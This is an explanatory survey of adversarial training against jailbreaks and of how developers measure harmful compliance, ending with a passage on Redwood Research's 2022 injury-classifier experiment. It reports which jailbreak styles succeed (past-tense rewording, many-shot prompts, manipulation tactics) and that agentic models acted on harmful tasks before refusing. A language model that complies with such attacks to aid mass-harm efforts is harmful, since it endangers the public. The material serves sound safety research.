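# Adversarial training and its limits in preventing catastrophic compliance by language models

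## Catastrophic compliance and adversarial training explained

Catastrophic compliance is when a language model gives substantive help with something that could lead to mass harm, such as a biological weapon, a chemical weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers train their models to refuse, but people who want the help look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past the refusal. Adversarial training makes the search for jailbreaks part of training. An attacker, which can be a person, a program or another model, looks for inputs on which the model fails. The developer then trains the model, known as the defender, to behave well on those inputs, and the attacker searches again.

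How much harm counts as "mass" is partly a matter of convention. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law archived by AGORA, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as one route to such an incident. It excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It covers cyber attacks only when a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight, whereas catastrophic compliance also includes helping a human attacker.

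### Willingness and ability

A model does this kind of harm only if it both agrees to help and is able to. As a rough formula:

$$P(\text{real help}) = P(\text{agrees}) \times P(\text{answer is good} \mid \text{agrees})$$

A weak model can comply with every harmful request without hurting anyone. With a strong model, the probability that compliance leads to harm is close to one, so nearly all the protection has to come from lowering the probability that the model complies.

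Developers measure the two factors, ability and willingness, under opposite conditions. For the tests in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company switched its safeguards off to measure ability, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do, and on to measure refusal. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing crashes and building exploits for known software vulnerabilities. With safeguards, it complied with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use requests in an in-house hacking test. The two tests use different tasks, so multiplying these figures would not give a meaningful result. The earlier *Grok 4 model card* (2025) calls the second factor "willingness to assist with serious crimes".

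Checking whether a jailbroken model gives *good* help is hard because most testers lack the expertise to judge something like a weapon design. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the accuracy of the answers. Before the attacks, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 95% of the school maths questions. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance made it answer with little loss of accuracy. Methods in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request also got answers, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. An evaluator who counts only refusals would record both as successful attacks. The drop in accuracy is not much of a safeguard, though, because an attacker can pick the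 method that reduces accuracy least.

Models can also agree to tasks they cannot perform. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) used reinforcement learning to remove refusal from models and found that they then accepted requests whether or not they could carry them out. One model reported completing an action outside the chat that it had no means to take.

### Ordinary refusal training and its rare failures

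Ordinary refusal training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the refusals become likely. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. xAI describes this combination for Grok 4.6 and reports a compliance rate of 0.93% on a broad set of harmful queries in six languages, meaning the model helped with that share of the queries when they were asked without a jailbreak. On some products, filters and standing instructions contribute to this figure as well as training.

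Both stages lower an average. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers adds almost nothing to that average, and the developer may never sample it, in which case training won't correct it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured such rare failures by putting 313 harmful questions to five small open models, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per question, always choosing the likeliest next word, it gave harmful help on 1.6% of the questions. When it gave 10,000 answers per question with normal randomness, it gave harmful help at least once on 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

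Some of that rise could come from errors by the judge, the model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful help. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the questions as failures even if every answer were safe. But the same judge flagged far fewer questions for Olmo, which suggests that its false alarms are rarer than that, at least on answers like Olmo's. Most of the questions concern ordinary crimes such as phishing, so the percentages provide little direct evidence about weapons.

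Any failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query will happen once a day on average in a service that takes a million queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For most faults, a developer can accept that gap and patch what users report, but a patch may come too late if the model has already given the wrong person a complete answer about a pathogen.

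Results on plain requests are also a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack, so evaluators have to test for the worst case directly. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) studied four open models that refused all 100 requests in a standard test when each always chose its most likely next word. They traced the tree of other probable continuations and added up the probability of the harmful branches. The total was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, about fifty times the 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the worst result for each. The order reversed, with Qwen rising to 0.907 and Mistral to 0.782.

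### The loop and its objective

Adversarial training searches for a model's failures during training. Each round starts with a search for inputs that make the current model comply. A judge labels the results so that only real failures are used for training. The developer then trains the model to refuse on those inputs. The next round attacks the updated model, because the old jailbreaks may no longer work and new ones may have appeared. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method for "high-stakes" settings, where even one failure in deployment could be a catastrophe. The proposal requires the attacks to sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs.

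The loop is an attempt to solve a min-max problem. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, set it out for language models. With the chance of compliance written as a single symbol, $C$, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)}\; C_{\theta}(x', x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x$ for one of the $|\mathcal{D}|$ harmful requests in the collection $\mathcal{D}$. The set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains every prompt $x'$ that the attacker may build from $x$ while keeping its intent. $C_{\theta}(x', x)$ is the probability that the model answers the prompt $x'$ in a way that complies with the original request $x$. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the version of each request with the highest chance of compliance. The developer then solves the outer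 part by choosing weights that minimize the average of these highest chances over all the requests.

A toy case shows the difference from ordinary training. Suppose there are two requests, each with one plain wording and two rewordings, and the model complies at these rates:

| | Plain | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Request B | 0% | 10% | 0% |

A test on plain wordings gives 0%, and the average over all six cells is about 12%. The min-max objective averages the worst cell in each row, 60% and 10%, to get 35%, most of which comes from request A.

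Even 35% understates the 60%, because the objective still averages over requests. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with WARDEN, a method that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. This moves the objective partway from the average towards the single worst request. That seems the right direction for catastrophic harms, because doing well on request B doesn't help the victims of request A.

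A model that refuses everything also achieves a perfect score of zero under this formula. Developers therefore add a second term for harmless prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, for example, penalise the model for drifting away from its original answers to ordinary chat questions. How well such a term works has to be tested. When it fails, the model usually over-refuses, meaning that it refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

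What the model learns also depends on how the developer carries out the outer step. Developers commonly write a stock refusal for each jailbreak and raise the probability of that refusal's words. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced a Qwen model trained this way to start with the first few words of a compliant answer, its chance of refusing dropped sharply. It had learned to open with a refusal, but not to refuse after it had begun to comply.

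The method came from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers against the worst small change to an image's pixels. They set a precise limit on how far each pixel may move. A low enough worst-case loss guarantees that no change within that limit will fool the classifier, but the guarantee does not cover changes outside it. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why text is harder. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them gradually towards a failure, as with pixel values. No natural boundary separates allowed prompts from the rest. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so a fallible judge has to decide what counts as compliance.

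For a language model, the "max" in the formula is only the worst input that a particular attacker found. A low value after training is evidence that the model resists that attacker, but an adaptive attacker, who changes method to suit the defence, may do better.

### New attacks and new harms

A model's training set can leave out new attacks, which are unfamiliar ways of asking for a known harm, and new harms, which the developer would object to but never listed. For example, a school might want a tutoring model to refuse to do pupils' homework, but train it only on maths problems. A pupil who asks for one of the same sums in Swahili is trying a new attack, while one who asks for a finished French translation exercise is asking for a new harm. In the formula, the Swahili request is missing from $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and the French exercise is an $x$ missing from $\mathcal{D}$.

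An unlisted toxin could count as a new harm or as another instance of "chemical weapons", depending on how narrow the harm categories are. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A better automated attacker can find more rewordings of a request it already has, but it has much less to work from when nobody has identified that kind of request as harmful. Developers do not claim that their lists are complete. xAI, for example, acknowledges in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) that it is difficult to anticipate everything the public might do with a model.

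New attacks on known harms are still a problem, although the best defences have improved considerably. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that a model can resist a complex, computer-optimised attack string yet comply when someone rephrases the request in the past tense. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. By July 2026, results were more mixed. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Estimated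 costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. Those tests cover whole systems, including filters, so they do not isolate the effect of training.

Such gains need not carry over from one harm to another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse requests and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributed the difference to companies' dedicated investment in a subset of misuse requests. The comparison shows that strong refusal in one category can coexist with weak refusal in another. It is suggestive evidence at best about new harms, because the developers presumably knew of the "other" content and had simply spent less on it.

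Two models can have the same loss on every request in $\mathcal{D}$ and behave differently on a request outside it. One may have learned something general, such as a reluctance to help people hurt others, while the other has learned only to react to the vocabulary of the listed topics. Only experiments can tell the two apart. They should establish what a compliance score measures, whether adversarial training lowers it, how much over-refusal and lost ability the training causes, and what a lower score implies about harms nobody listed. The last is hard to test because an experimenter has to name a harm to measure it, so experimenters usually leave a known category out of training and treat it as unforeseen.

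## How developers score a model's willingness to help with harm

To measure a model's compliance rate, a developer chooses harm categories, writes requests in each, sometimes wraps them in jailbreaks, collects the model's answers and has a judge decide which ones count as help. Each step involves choices, and these can easily change the rate by more than the gap between two competing models.

### From a list of crimes to a percentage

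To test Grok 4 in 2025, for example, xAI wrote queries showing clear intent to commit crimes against people, property and society. It translated them into several languages, which brought the total to thousands. It gave the model each query in three ways: unaltered, with a jailbreak in the user's message, and with a jailbreak in the system message, which holds the standing instructions that a business customer can set. A second model graded whether each answer was a proper refusal.

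Through the API, the interface for businesses and programmers, Grok 4 answered 0% of the plain queries, 0% with the user jailbreak and 1% with the system jailbreak. The consumer version answered 0% of the plain queries and 1% with the user jailbreak. It had no system jailbreak test because its users cannot write a system message.

xAI rounds these figures to two decimal places, so 0.00 means anything below half a percent. In a set of 3,000 queries, 14 harmful answers would still appear as zero. Translation also makes a test set look bigger than it is. If each query appears in all six languages, 3,000 queries contain only 500 different requests, and a model that refuses one in English will probably refuse it in Spanish too. The newer Grok 4.6, with its 0.93%, looks like a step backwards from 0.00, but nobody can tell from the two numbers alone unless the queries and the grader stayed the same.

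The queries also had to make the criminal purpose obvious. This makes grading easier because refusal is clearly the right answer, but someone planning a chemical attack has good reason to pose as a student or a safety officer. xAI's policy was for Grok 4 to refuse only when the intent was clear, on the grounds that a model with limited context often cannot tell malice from curiosity. The test therefore covers the cases where the policy is easiest to follow.

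The score also depends on safeguards outside the trained model. xAI placed its refusal policy in the system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks, and found that both greatly reduced harmful answers. It also ran filters that rejected some classes of request, including those about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone testing whether a training method works needs to know which layer refused a request, even though it makes no difference to a customer.

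The same model did much worse when it had tools. On AgentHarm, a public set of multi-step malicious tasks, Grok 4 complied with 14% of requests without a jailbreak. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, reported a similar problem in newer models. The evaluation company Arena took 735 dangerous requests about hacking, fraud and privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave them to 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in a sandbox with no network connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

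Arena also found that the model complied in 26.9% of runs that it began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% of runs that it began with a written reply. This doesn't prove that making a model write first would make it safer, because a model that is going to help may start work sooner. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before it finally refused, and a judge who reads only the last message would score those runs as clean refusals.

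### Mark schemes and harmless twins

Sorting answers into "refused" and "complied" loses a lot of information, because one answer may mention a weapon in general terms while another gives usable instructions. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *FORTRESS* by writing a separate mark scheme for every request. Their public test set has 500 harmful prompts: 180 on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 on political violence and terrorism, and 188 on crime and fraud.

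Experienced red-teamers, who attack models to find their failures, first tried their tactics on models from several companies. They divided their effort roughly evenly among the companies, since prompts tuned against one company's models would make that company look worse than its rivals. They then wrote the final prompts, and another expert checked each one. All 500 prompts use some adversarial tactic, so the results are closer to an attack success rate than to a compliance rate on plain requests.

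For each prompt, an expert wrote four to seven yes/no questions about the answer, such as whether it names specific chemical precursors for an explosive. Three models, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question, and the majority vote counted. The harm score for one answer is

$$\text{harm score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{questions with a majority "yes"}}{\text{questions in the rubric}}$$

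An answer with three majority "yes" votes out of five scores 60. The average over all the prompts is the model's average risk score.

That average is easy to misread as the percentage of requests that succeeded. A score of 50 could come from a model that answers half the prompts in full and refuses the rest, or from one that gives half of the listed details every time. For mass harm, the first model seems considerably more dangerous because it gives complete answers. The questions also carry equal weight, although a single detail may be all an attacker was missing.

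Each harmful prompt has a harmless twin on the same subject. One pair concerns the Brink's robbery in Boston in 1950. The harmful version asks for a modernised account that explains how the thieves disable present-day security systems, while the harmless version asks what happened. The percentage of harmless twins that a model refuses is its over-refusal score. Some of the results from 2025, all for models that newer ones have long since replaced, were:

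| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |

The over-refusal scores correspond to 3 refusals out of 500 harmless prompts for DeepSeek-R1, 26 for o1 and 109 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper's abstract gives 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1, but that would be less than one prompt.) The risk score for o1 was 72% lower than DeepSeek-R1's, and o1 refused 23 more harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score was less than eight points below o1's, and it refused 83 more prompts than o1. A low risk score can therefore come with very different amounts of over-refusal. But because the models come from different companies, the scores don't show how much more over-refusal any one developer would have to accept for more safety.

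This is why paired scores are useful for judging adversarial training. If the risk score falls and the over-refusal score stays the same, the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the over-refusal score rises as the risk score falls, the developer may only have made the model more cautious. The scores moved the other way between two Anthropic models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet refusing fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but giving more harmful help.

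The breakdown by type of harm should be read more cautiously because some of the groups are small. There are 37 chemical prompts, 30 biological ones and 9 on illegal weapons. The model o3 had a risk score of only 3.57 on illegal weapons, but with nine prompts, one fully harmful answer in place of a refusal would have added 11 points. Knight and colleagues left out offensive hacking because they could not separate harmful help from legitimate security work clearly enough to score it automatically.

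A test also becomes less useful once developers can see its prompts, because those prompts can end up in training data. Scale AI, which developed FORTRESS, therefore includes private prompts in its public ranking.

### Combining several tests in one index

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five tests. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes four as versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. CyberSecEval covers the hacking that FORTRESS omits, and OR-Bench tests for over-refusal. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

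The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that refusals count double in an ordinary weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{harmful requests refused} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{harmless requests answered}$$

A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones gets the same score, 86, as a model that refuses 85% and answers 88%. The second model helps with fifteen times as many harmful requests. Somebody choosing a customer-service model might reasonably be indifferent between the two, but somebody worried about nerve agents needs the refusal rate by itself, preferably for chemical weapons alone.

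Artificial Analysis restricts the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its taxonomy lists offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis has also postponed malicious tool calls, the kind of behaviour that Arena tested, to a later version.

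The index's lack of bias tests matters little for catastrophic compliance, but its restriction to clear-cut harms is a bigger limitation. Much of the knowledge behind a biological attack also has ordinary medical uses, and a patient attacker will present requests for it as medical questions. Industry partners also chose the harms of most concern, so the index tests harms that developers already know about and have probably trained against, not new ones.

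Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models on local machines without safety filters. This setup is realistic because a person who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But the ranking compares complete products with bare models, so an open-weight model could have better refusal training than a closed one and still rank below it.

### What current models report

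Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards report a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests that the model answers safely. The compliance rate is 100% minus this share.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported high harmless response rates for Claude Opus 5 on single-message requests, with over-refusal among the lowest of its recent models. The model handled harmful requests somewhat better with the claude.ai website's standing instructions than through the API without them. In longer conversations, its answers in some harm-reduction contexts tended to be longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted, a problem that a simple count of refusals would not show.

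The next large model rarely over-refused but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so a small rise in its compliance rate matters more than it would in a weaker model.

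Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so one set of weights can have two quite different compliance rates. Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters for biology and hacking, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced their successors in November, describes the same arrangement.

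The filters also complicate outside testing. When Claude Fable 5 declined a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes answered in its place. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis included those replacement answers in its scores. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The refusals counted against the model because these were tests of ability, though the same behaviour would earn an almost perfect score on a test of willingness that contained only harmful requests.

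Independent testers make it easier to compare companies. The AI security firm Gray Swan runs the same private tests on 54 models, with attacks in single messages and in longer conversations. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%. xAI's near-zero rates don't show that Grok 4 was safer than these models, because the attacks and judges differ.

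Developers still publish fewer comparable scores for safety than for ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on ability benchmarks, and that benchmarking for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with the technology.

### When the judge is wrong

Developers usually use another model to judge the answers, because there can be hundreds of thousands of them, too many to read by hand. Early tests searched for words such as "sorry" to detect refusals, but this fails when a model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. Model judges catch most such cases, though they still miss some harmful answers and flag some safe ones.

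The two kinds of error have very different effects depending on how often the tested model really complies. Take a judge that catches 94% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Give it 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 94 of those and flags 198 of the 9,900 safe answers, so the reported compliance rate is 2.92% when the true rate is 1%. If 8,000 of the answers were harmful, the same judge would report 75.6% instead of 80%. In general,

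$$\text{reported rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true compliance rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags.

A judge's false alarms can hide the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose training cuts the true compliance rate from 1% to 0.1%. The judge's reported rate falls only from 2.92% to 2.09%, because nearly everything it now flags is a false alarm. A developer could correct for this if it knew the false-alarm rate $f$ exactly, but small errors in $f$ change the result substantially. With a reported rate of 2.92%, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would imply a true compliance rate of about 1.5%, and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would imply one of about 0.5%. For a model that seldom complies, it is better to have people read every flagged answer, along with a sample of the unflagged ones to find compliance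 the judge missed.

Knight and colleagues compared their judges with human graders. o3 flagged 96.3% of the items that humans marked as harmful, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 91.2%. Humans agreed with 89.8% of o3's flags and 92.9% of Claude's. Together, these rates imply that o3 flagged about 7% more items than the humans did, and Claude about 2% fewer. Switching from one judge to the other would therefore change the same model's score by several percent of its value. The majority vote of all three judges came within about 2% of the human count.

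Their figures also show why a judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not carry over to another. The panel agreed with the human graders 89% of the time. It caught 93.9% of harmful items, and 92.0% of its flags were right. If those numbers all describe the same items, roughly three quarters of the items were harmful, and the panel wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe ones. The high share of harmful items makes sense because the human labels came from the stage when red-teamers were developing prompts that worked. False alarms are presumably much rarer on flat refusals, which are easy to recognise. Still, a judge whose flags are 92% right on a set of mostly harmful answers can be wrong in most of its flags when very few answers are harmful.

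Answers that comply but are useless are harder to score. Nikolić and colleagues showed with mathematics tests that a jailbroken model can give confident wrong answers. Scoring an answer on whether it names specific chemicals does not show whether they are the right ones. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers lacked the deep subject knowledge of some real attackers, which limits how well they could judge the answers. Counting faulty instructions as harmful help overstates the present danger, especially if the developer has removed hazardous material from the training data and the model lacks the knowledge to help. It may still be the safer mistake when measuring willingness, since a more capable model that was equally willing would give working instructions.

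A judge can also make the opposite mistake and give a low harm score to an answer that looks incomplete. An attacker who already has most of a procedure may need only one correction to it, and a judge could easily rate that correction harmless because the answer doesn't contain the full procedure.

### Rare failures and repeated attempts

Even a perfect judge cannot turn a small test into evidence of a very low rate. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 requests. If its true compliance rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be

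$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

A model that complies with 0.3% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, a test with that result therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%. After $n$ answers without a failure, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that a model complies less than once in a million requests would take about three million answers without a failure.

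These limits are much looser within a single category. A model that gave no harmful help on any of the 30 biological prompts in FORTRESS could still have a true rate of nearly 10% on prompts of that kind. A rate measured over thousands of requests about assorted crimes is more useful if the developer also reports how many of them were about weapons capable of mass harm.

The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will face. That might be roughly true for ordinary users, but it is false for attackers, who drop the wordings that fail and build on the ones that nearly work.

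An attacker can also just ask again. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At Gray Swan's rates for chemical weapons, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

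Real attempts are not independent, though. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every request has a 0.1% chance of working on each attempt, or that one request in a thousand always works and the rest never do. After 1,000 attempts at each request, about 63% of requests would have succeeded at least once in the first case, but only 0.1% in the second.

Arena's test ran each request five times, which allows a rough check of whether the model is equally likely to comply with every request. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs. If each run of every request had independently carried that chance, about 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once in five runs. 凤凰网科技 reported that 68.3% did. The model therefore reliably helps with some requests and reliably refuses others, with an uncertain group in between. Across all 15 models, compliance rose from 15% in a single run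 to 28.8% over five.

So the formula that treats attempts as independent exaggerates what an attacker gains by repeating one fixed request. This is only slightly reassuring, because the attacker can switch to a wording on which the model often fails. Companies that run their own models can watch for suspicious accounts and shut them down after a few dozen tries, but nobody can do this for a model running on the attacker's own computer.

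### Plain requests and the worst case

All of these calculations depend on which attacks the tester included. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% under adversarial attack. Testing more direct requests would have made the first figure more precise without measuring compliance under adversarial attack.

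Adding jailbreaks to the test helps, but averaging the results across them can still understate the risk, since an attacker needs only one technique that works. For catastrophic harm, the useful measure is the share of requests for which at least one technique succeeds.

Knight and colleagues took the highest harm score that any of their 26 models received on each prompt, as if an attacker could consult all of them and keep the most harmful answer. These scores averaged 89.0, compared with 78.05 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring single model. Psychological and social manipulation worked best overall, and changes to style or language worked least well, so a test made up mostly of odd spellings and unusual formatting would have made every model look safer.

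Some evaluators measure the effort an attack takes instead of the share of requests that succeed. They report the time a skilled person needs to find a failure, the computation the search uses or, as in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the estimated price of a reliable jailbreak. These measures better reflect the threat from determined attackers, who keep trying until something works.

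## Redwood Research's injury classifier, 2022

In an early experiment on adversarial training, the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research measured its defence by how long people took to break it. The work began in 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, and trained a model with only 304 million parameters. Although it is now dated, later work on catastrophic compliance has the same aim, and Redwood's researchers were unusually frank about how far short of it they fell.

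Ziegler and colleagues called that aim high-stakes reliability. In a high-stakes setting, as they define it, the developer must maintain good average performance on the intended task while preventing a kind of failure that must never happen in deployment. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe by inspecting an output, but that inspection is too expensive to continue after release. A developer might pay people to read tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions.

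Very low failure rates are also hard to measure, so the researchers instead measured how often the classifier failed on inputs that attackers had written to cause failures, and how hard it was to find a new failure.

### A story generator and its filter

Redwood Research used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophe. A language model trained on fan fiction, called the generator, continued three sentences of a story with a fourth. The new sentence was not allowed to introduce an injury, or to reveal that an earlier one was worse than the reader would expect. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

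The researchers trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability that a sentence described an injury, rather than training the generator to avoid injuries. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and had the generator write another, up to 100 times. This filter was the defender, and it failed catastrophically when it let through a sentence that described an injury.

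Redwood chose injuries partly because no computer program can check for them reliably. Daniel Ziegler, the lead author, said in an interview (Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022) that research on real catastrophes will eventually have to deal with such fuzzy judgements. If researchers had an automatic checker, they would be tempted to use it far more often than they could ever consult a person.

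The filter rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Raters saw little difference in quality. They preferred the final filter's output to unfiltered sentences 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half (50% would mean no difference).

This small loss of quality probably depends on the task. A story can continue in almost any direction, so the system can discard a good sentence and find another just as good. Ziegler told Filan that the same caution would probably reduce quality more on tasks with less freedom. A chemistry student who asks a specific question needs an answer to that question, so a filter that blocked a quarter of such answers would refuse far too often.

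### Three rounds of attack

The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a human-labelled continuation. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the researchers chose passages likely to contain one. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new one after each round.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets describing injuries by hand on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once the score fell below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.

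For the second round, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-3 paraphrase the handwritten attacks. They kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted and paid people to label them, because a paraphrase might no longer describe an injury. Only 21% still described one. The method was still useful, since people can check a snippet much faster than they can write one.

In the third round, contractors edited injurious snippets using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractors had to pick changes that kept the injury. This round added 4,904 examples.

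Each time the researchers added adversarial snippets, they removed the same number of ordinary ones at random. All four classifiers therefore trained on 166,210 snippets, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount. By the end, 18,910 of the snippets, about 11%, came from attacks. The researchers also tried to train a language model as the attacker. This did not work well, though later researchers took the idea much further.

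### No visible difference on ordinary stories

To test the classifiers on ordinary material, the researchers collected 100,033 fresh snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious:

| Classifier | Adversarial snippets added | Injurious snippets missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 2 | 25.5% |
| After unaided attacks | 1,492 | 3 | 27.0% |
| After paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 | 27.8% |
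| After tool-assisted attacks | 4,904 | 2 | 24.5% |

The test could not distinguish the four classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so one classifier could have been ten times as reliable as another without the test detecting the difference.

The miss rate also differs from the failure rate of the whole system. When a story is heading for a fight, the generator may propose twenty injurious sentences before a harmless one, and the filter has to catch all twenty. Such stories deserve more weight in the estimate. Ziegler and colleagues used

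$$\hat F = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{a_i}$$

where the sums run over the snippets that the filter accepted, $c_i$ is 1 if snippet $i$ is injurious and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ is the share of the generator's continuations that the filter accepts for that story. If the filter accepts one continuation in twenty, the snippet counts twenty times.

By this estimate, the baseline system failed 3.0 times per 100,000 outputs (about once every 33,000 sentences) and the final system 2.2 times. The error ranges were 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, so the difference is not evidence of an improvement either.

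All the misses in the table came from four snippets. The researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it. The final classifier missed two of the others. In one of these, a speaker says that a man had not looked so good the last time they saw him, but he might have been either hurt or drunk.

### Time to find a failure

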